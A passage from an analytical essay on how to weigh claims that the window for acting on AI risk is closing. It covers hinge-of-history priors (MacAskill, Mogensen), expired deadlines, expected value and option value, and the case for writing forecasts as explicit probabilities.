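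MacAskill argues that people should begin by treating themselves as random members of everyone who ever lives. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. With a hundred trillion people, it is one in 100 million. Raising that second figure to one in ten would require evidence about ten million times more likely to appear if a person were among that million than if they were not. A typical clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance gives a factor of about three.

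He adds that when people seem to live at the decisive moment, it is more likely that they have reasoned badly. Present events are vivid, and people who want action have a motive to exaggerate. His example is Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did conquer them, so Li Si may well have been right that there was an opportunity, but it is doubtful that it was the only one in 10,000 ages.

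People who call this a decisive time usually do so because they think humanity might not survive it. Mogensen (2022) objects in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill's version of the claim instead assumes survival and a vast future population. Without that assumption, the prior is the average of 1/N over the possible population sizes N, not 1 divided by the average N.

The average of 1/N can be much larger than 1 divided by the average N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that N is 10 and a 90% chance that it is a million. The average N is about 900,000, which would give a prior of roughly one in 900,000. But the average of 1/N is about one in a hundred, almost all of it from the case where N is 10.

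Mogensen calculates that a 10% chance of the present generation being the last would raise MacAskill's figure by at least thirteen orders of magnitude. The result is still only about one in 77,000, mainly because few people in any generation could be among the million most influential. A generation that turns out to be the last is automatically the most influential of those remaining, so the prior for the present generation as a whole would be at least 10%. Mogensen's arithmetic is right, but it does not show that the chance of being the last generation is as high as 10%, and much of the disagreement is about that number.

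MacAskill's second argument is that people's influence has grown with their knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches who summoned storms and knew almost nothing about how to improve the distant future, so that person would have done better to pass resources on to us. By the same reasoning, we should pass ours to people who will know more. Mogensen replies that the line between spending and investing is unclear, especially for someone who spends to benefit the distant future. MacAskill grants that rapid growth and living on a single planet make the present unusual.

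Karnofsky reaches a middle figure in *Forecasting transformative AI*. If there is a 10% chance that people will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 100 centuries, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. His own estimate for this century was still roughly a hundred times higher, so he accepted that he needed much more evidence. MacAskill has since moved in the same direction. He told 80,000 Hours that AI investment was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, and that this made the following five to ten years special. He also said that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, did not share many of his views.

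Most claims about AI windows don't depend on this being the most important century. A legislature can decide whether to require audits without knowing whether it is. In *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) examined six definitions of the hinge, proposed a seventh, and found that none met all their criteria. They also argued that strong action on present risks does not depend on the present being unique.

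A more useful prior would be how often a particular kind of remedy stops working within a few years, though that depends on which cases are compared. Controls on asbestos could still save lives eighty years after the first warning, while a ban on missile tests became much harder to check within about two years. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that the probability of any event that seems unique depends on which other events people group it with. An advocate who says the window for AI is closing should therefore say which past cases AI resembles.

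### What the record cannot contain

It is too early to judge recent decision points. In 1918, an analyst who relied on the latest British inquiries might well have marked Lucy Deane's 1898 warning about asbestos as a false alarm. Any current score for the 2023 AI warnings has the same weakness. Claims with short deadlines can also be checked first, so an early count will include the claims with the shortest deadlines, leave out those with longer ones, and probably overstate the false-alarm rate.

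If a missed decision point led to human extinction, nobody would be left to record it. The record therefore contains no such case, and this would be true whether the risk had been tiny or large. Past survival is thus weak reassurance about this kind of danger, but the absence of such cases is not evidence of a high risk either. Estimates of the risk have to come from near misses, smaller disasters and an understanding of how the technology could cause harm.

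AI also differs from the older cases in who gives the warnings. Thomas Midgley and his company defended leaded petrol. By contrast, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, warned in his own newsletter that commercial and geopolitical rivalries were "drowning out the larger existential-to-the-species aspects" of the technology (*Import AI 458*, 2026). He wrote that its development would continue at breakneck speed without a coordinated global slowdown.

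It is hard to say how much extra weight a maker's warning deserves. People who build a system know things about it that outsiders don't, and Midgley's company would hardly have issued such a warning about its own product. But talk of danger also advertises how powerful a product is, and large companies may welcome rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. A company also gives up less by issuing a warning that leaves it free to keep building than by issuing one that commits it to stop.

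Public warnings are easier to collect than old memos, but the people who issue them copy one another. Two independent warnings of the kind in the first example would raise a 10% prior to about 26%. If the second speaker only repeats the first, the probability should stay at 17%, the level after one warning. Several hundred signatures on one letter should count as much closer to one warning than to several hundred independent ones.

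### When a deadline passes

Many of the dates in AI campaigns, such as the one António Guterres set for a treaty on autonomous weapons, are requests rather than forecasts. Missing such a date shows that governments were unwilling or unable to agree, but it is weak evidence of whether the person asking was right.

Suppose instead that somebody predicts that a remedy will stop working by a certain year, and it is still available after that year. Readers should then trust that person's timing much less, but their belief in the danger should usually fall far less. In an invented example, a reader starts with even odds that a claimant is good at timing, where a good claimant gets 90% of deadlines right and a poor one 30%. The reader also thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that a deadline would pass uneventfully 80% of the time if it were real and every time if it were not.

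| Expired deadlines | Claimant is good at timing | Danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| One | 12.5% | 8% |
| Three | 0.3% | 5% |

The calculation treats each deadline as a separate test, which overstates the effect if one mistake produced all three. It still shows why a single failed prediction should not discredit a claim of danger, but a long series should begin to. The danger was real in 1941 even though three alerts that year proved false before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

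An expired forecast should reduce belief in the danger more if it was about the danger itself than if it was about how long governments had to respond. If a claimant said that models would by now be capable of some harmful act, and they are not, part of the case for the danger has failed. If the models are capable of it but governments still have time to respond, the claimant was wrong only about the timing. A claimant who explains the error and revises the forecast deserves more trust than one who just announces a new date.

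Karnofsky thinks people misread the history when they dismiss new AI forecasts because of past ones, as they often do. Drawing on a review of old predictions, he reports that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, that few experts afterwards discussed it as a medium-term possibility, and that the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. If he is right, there was one period of overconfidence rather than a continuous series of failed deadlines. He also cites a model that ignores the details of AI and uses only how long people have been trying to build it and how much they have invested. The model's best estimate was an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. But these forecasts are about when a technology will arrive, and someone who predicts that correctly could still be wrong about when regulation stops working.

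### Acting on a one-in-six chance

A probability of 17% may be enough to justify acting. Suppose a measure costs $10 million and the harm it is meant to prevent would cost $100 million. If the measure always works, its expected benefit is 0.17 × $100 million = $17 million, which is more than it costs. If it works only half the time, the expected benefit is $8.5 million, which is less. The measure breaks even when it works about 59% of the time.

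People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about the policy, because they disagree about whether it would work. In the nuclear cases, whether a policy would have worked was the hardest part of the four-part test to establish. A sensible precaution will also often turn out to have been unnecessary. In the first version of the example, a government that pays 10 will find five times out of six that no danger existed, and it would be outcome bias to call its decision a blunder for that reason.

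Very large losses make the calculation less trustworthy. If the loss were 100,000 instead of 100, a probability of one in 1,000 and a measure that works half the time would still give an expected gain of 50. By this arithmetic, almost any frightening story justifies some expense. MacAskill lists how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous value among the unsolved problems.

The same separation applies to timing. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) multiplies the probability of each timeline by how much good an action would do if that timeline were the true one. Some people argue instead that everyone should plan for a short window because their efforts would matter most there. But if a short window has a 20% chance and an effort would achieve 3 units of good in it, the expected value is 0.6 units. If a long window has an 80% chance and the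 effort would achieve 1 unit, the expected value is 0.8, so preparing for the long window would be slightly better even though each effort achieves less there.

### Keeping options open

Expected gains leave out the value of being able to decide later with better information. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for land that can never be restored once developed. When people can expect to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has an extra value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses.

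Suppose a dam would bring a benefit of 60, and the valley it would flood is worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability. The valley's average worth is 50, so building looks better. But suppose a year's research would reveal the true value, and waiting that year would reduce the dam's benefit to 55. People could then keep the valley if it is worth 100 and build the dam if it is worth nothing. They would get 77.5 on average, more than the 60 from building at once. The research doesn't have this value if people build first, because they can no longer use what they learn.

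This can support early restraint in AI, because a developer who withholds a model's weights this year can still release them next year. Withholding them is like holding off on a dam that would flood a valley while research continues.

It can also support waiting before regulating. The OECD notes that policy costs may be irreversible too, for instance when people buy equipment that has only one use. A large licensing system may be hard to dismantle once companies have organised themselves around it, even if the danger turns out to be small. MacAskill's advice to invest also favours waiting, because at a real return of 5% a sum becomes about 17,000 times larger in 200 years, and the people who spend it will know more.

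The argument can favor acting now or waiting, depending on which commitment would be harder to undo and whether waiting will bring useful information. Waiting won't bring useful information if nobody is doing the research, and the decision also has to account for the chance that the remedy stops working during the delay. A rule that expires after three years unless legislators renew it is attractive because it restrains an irreversible act without being irreversible itself, although companies may still make some investments that they can't recover.

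### Writing a claim down so that others can judge it

People who think time to intervene is running out can make their claims much easier to judge by writing down five things. Here is an invented example about tracking the specialised chips that run AI systems.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Option | Register every advanced AI chip when it is sold |
| Actor | The governments of the countries where companies design and make the chips |
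| Sign of closure | Makers outside those countries supply more than a quarter of new chips |
| Date | 31 December 2029 |
| Probability | 30% if governments do nothing before then |

The condition in the last line keeps the claim from looking like a false alarm if governments act and prevent the change. Someone who disagrees with the claim should also be able to observe the sign of closure, and it helps to name in advance who will decide whether the sign has appeared.

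Forecasting research gives good reason to include the number. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts of geopolitical events and replaced the exact percentages with broad categories like those behind common verbal expressions. The forecasts consistently became less accurate, and the researchers concluded that explicit probabilities are justified even in a field as complex as world politics. Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, which is encouraging for people who forecast disasters. His co-author Barbara Mellers added that vague categories lose the most information when applied to the best forecasters' predictions.

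Numerical probabilities also let others measure a forecaster's accuracy. The Brier score for a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event occurs and 0.09 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. One score means little, because unlikely events sometimes happen. An average over dozens of forecasts begins to show who is more accurate, and *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) reports that some forecasters are consistently more accurate than others. For that reason, claimants should record all their forecasts, including those that end up scoring badly.

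Research on forecasting tournaments may not fully apply to decision windows for AI. Tournaments favour questions that can be settled fairly soon, and MacAskill observes that people know very little about how to forecast well more than a few years ahead. Later readers may still feel that the outcome was obvious, but a written forecast lets them compare that feeling with the probability the forecaster gave at the time, such as 30%.
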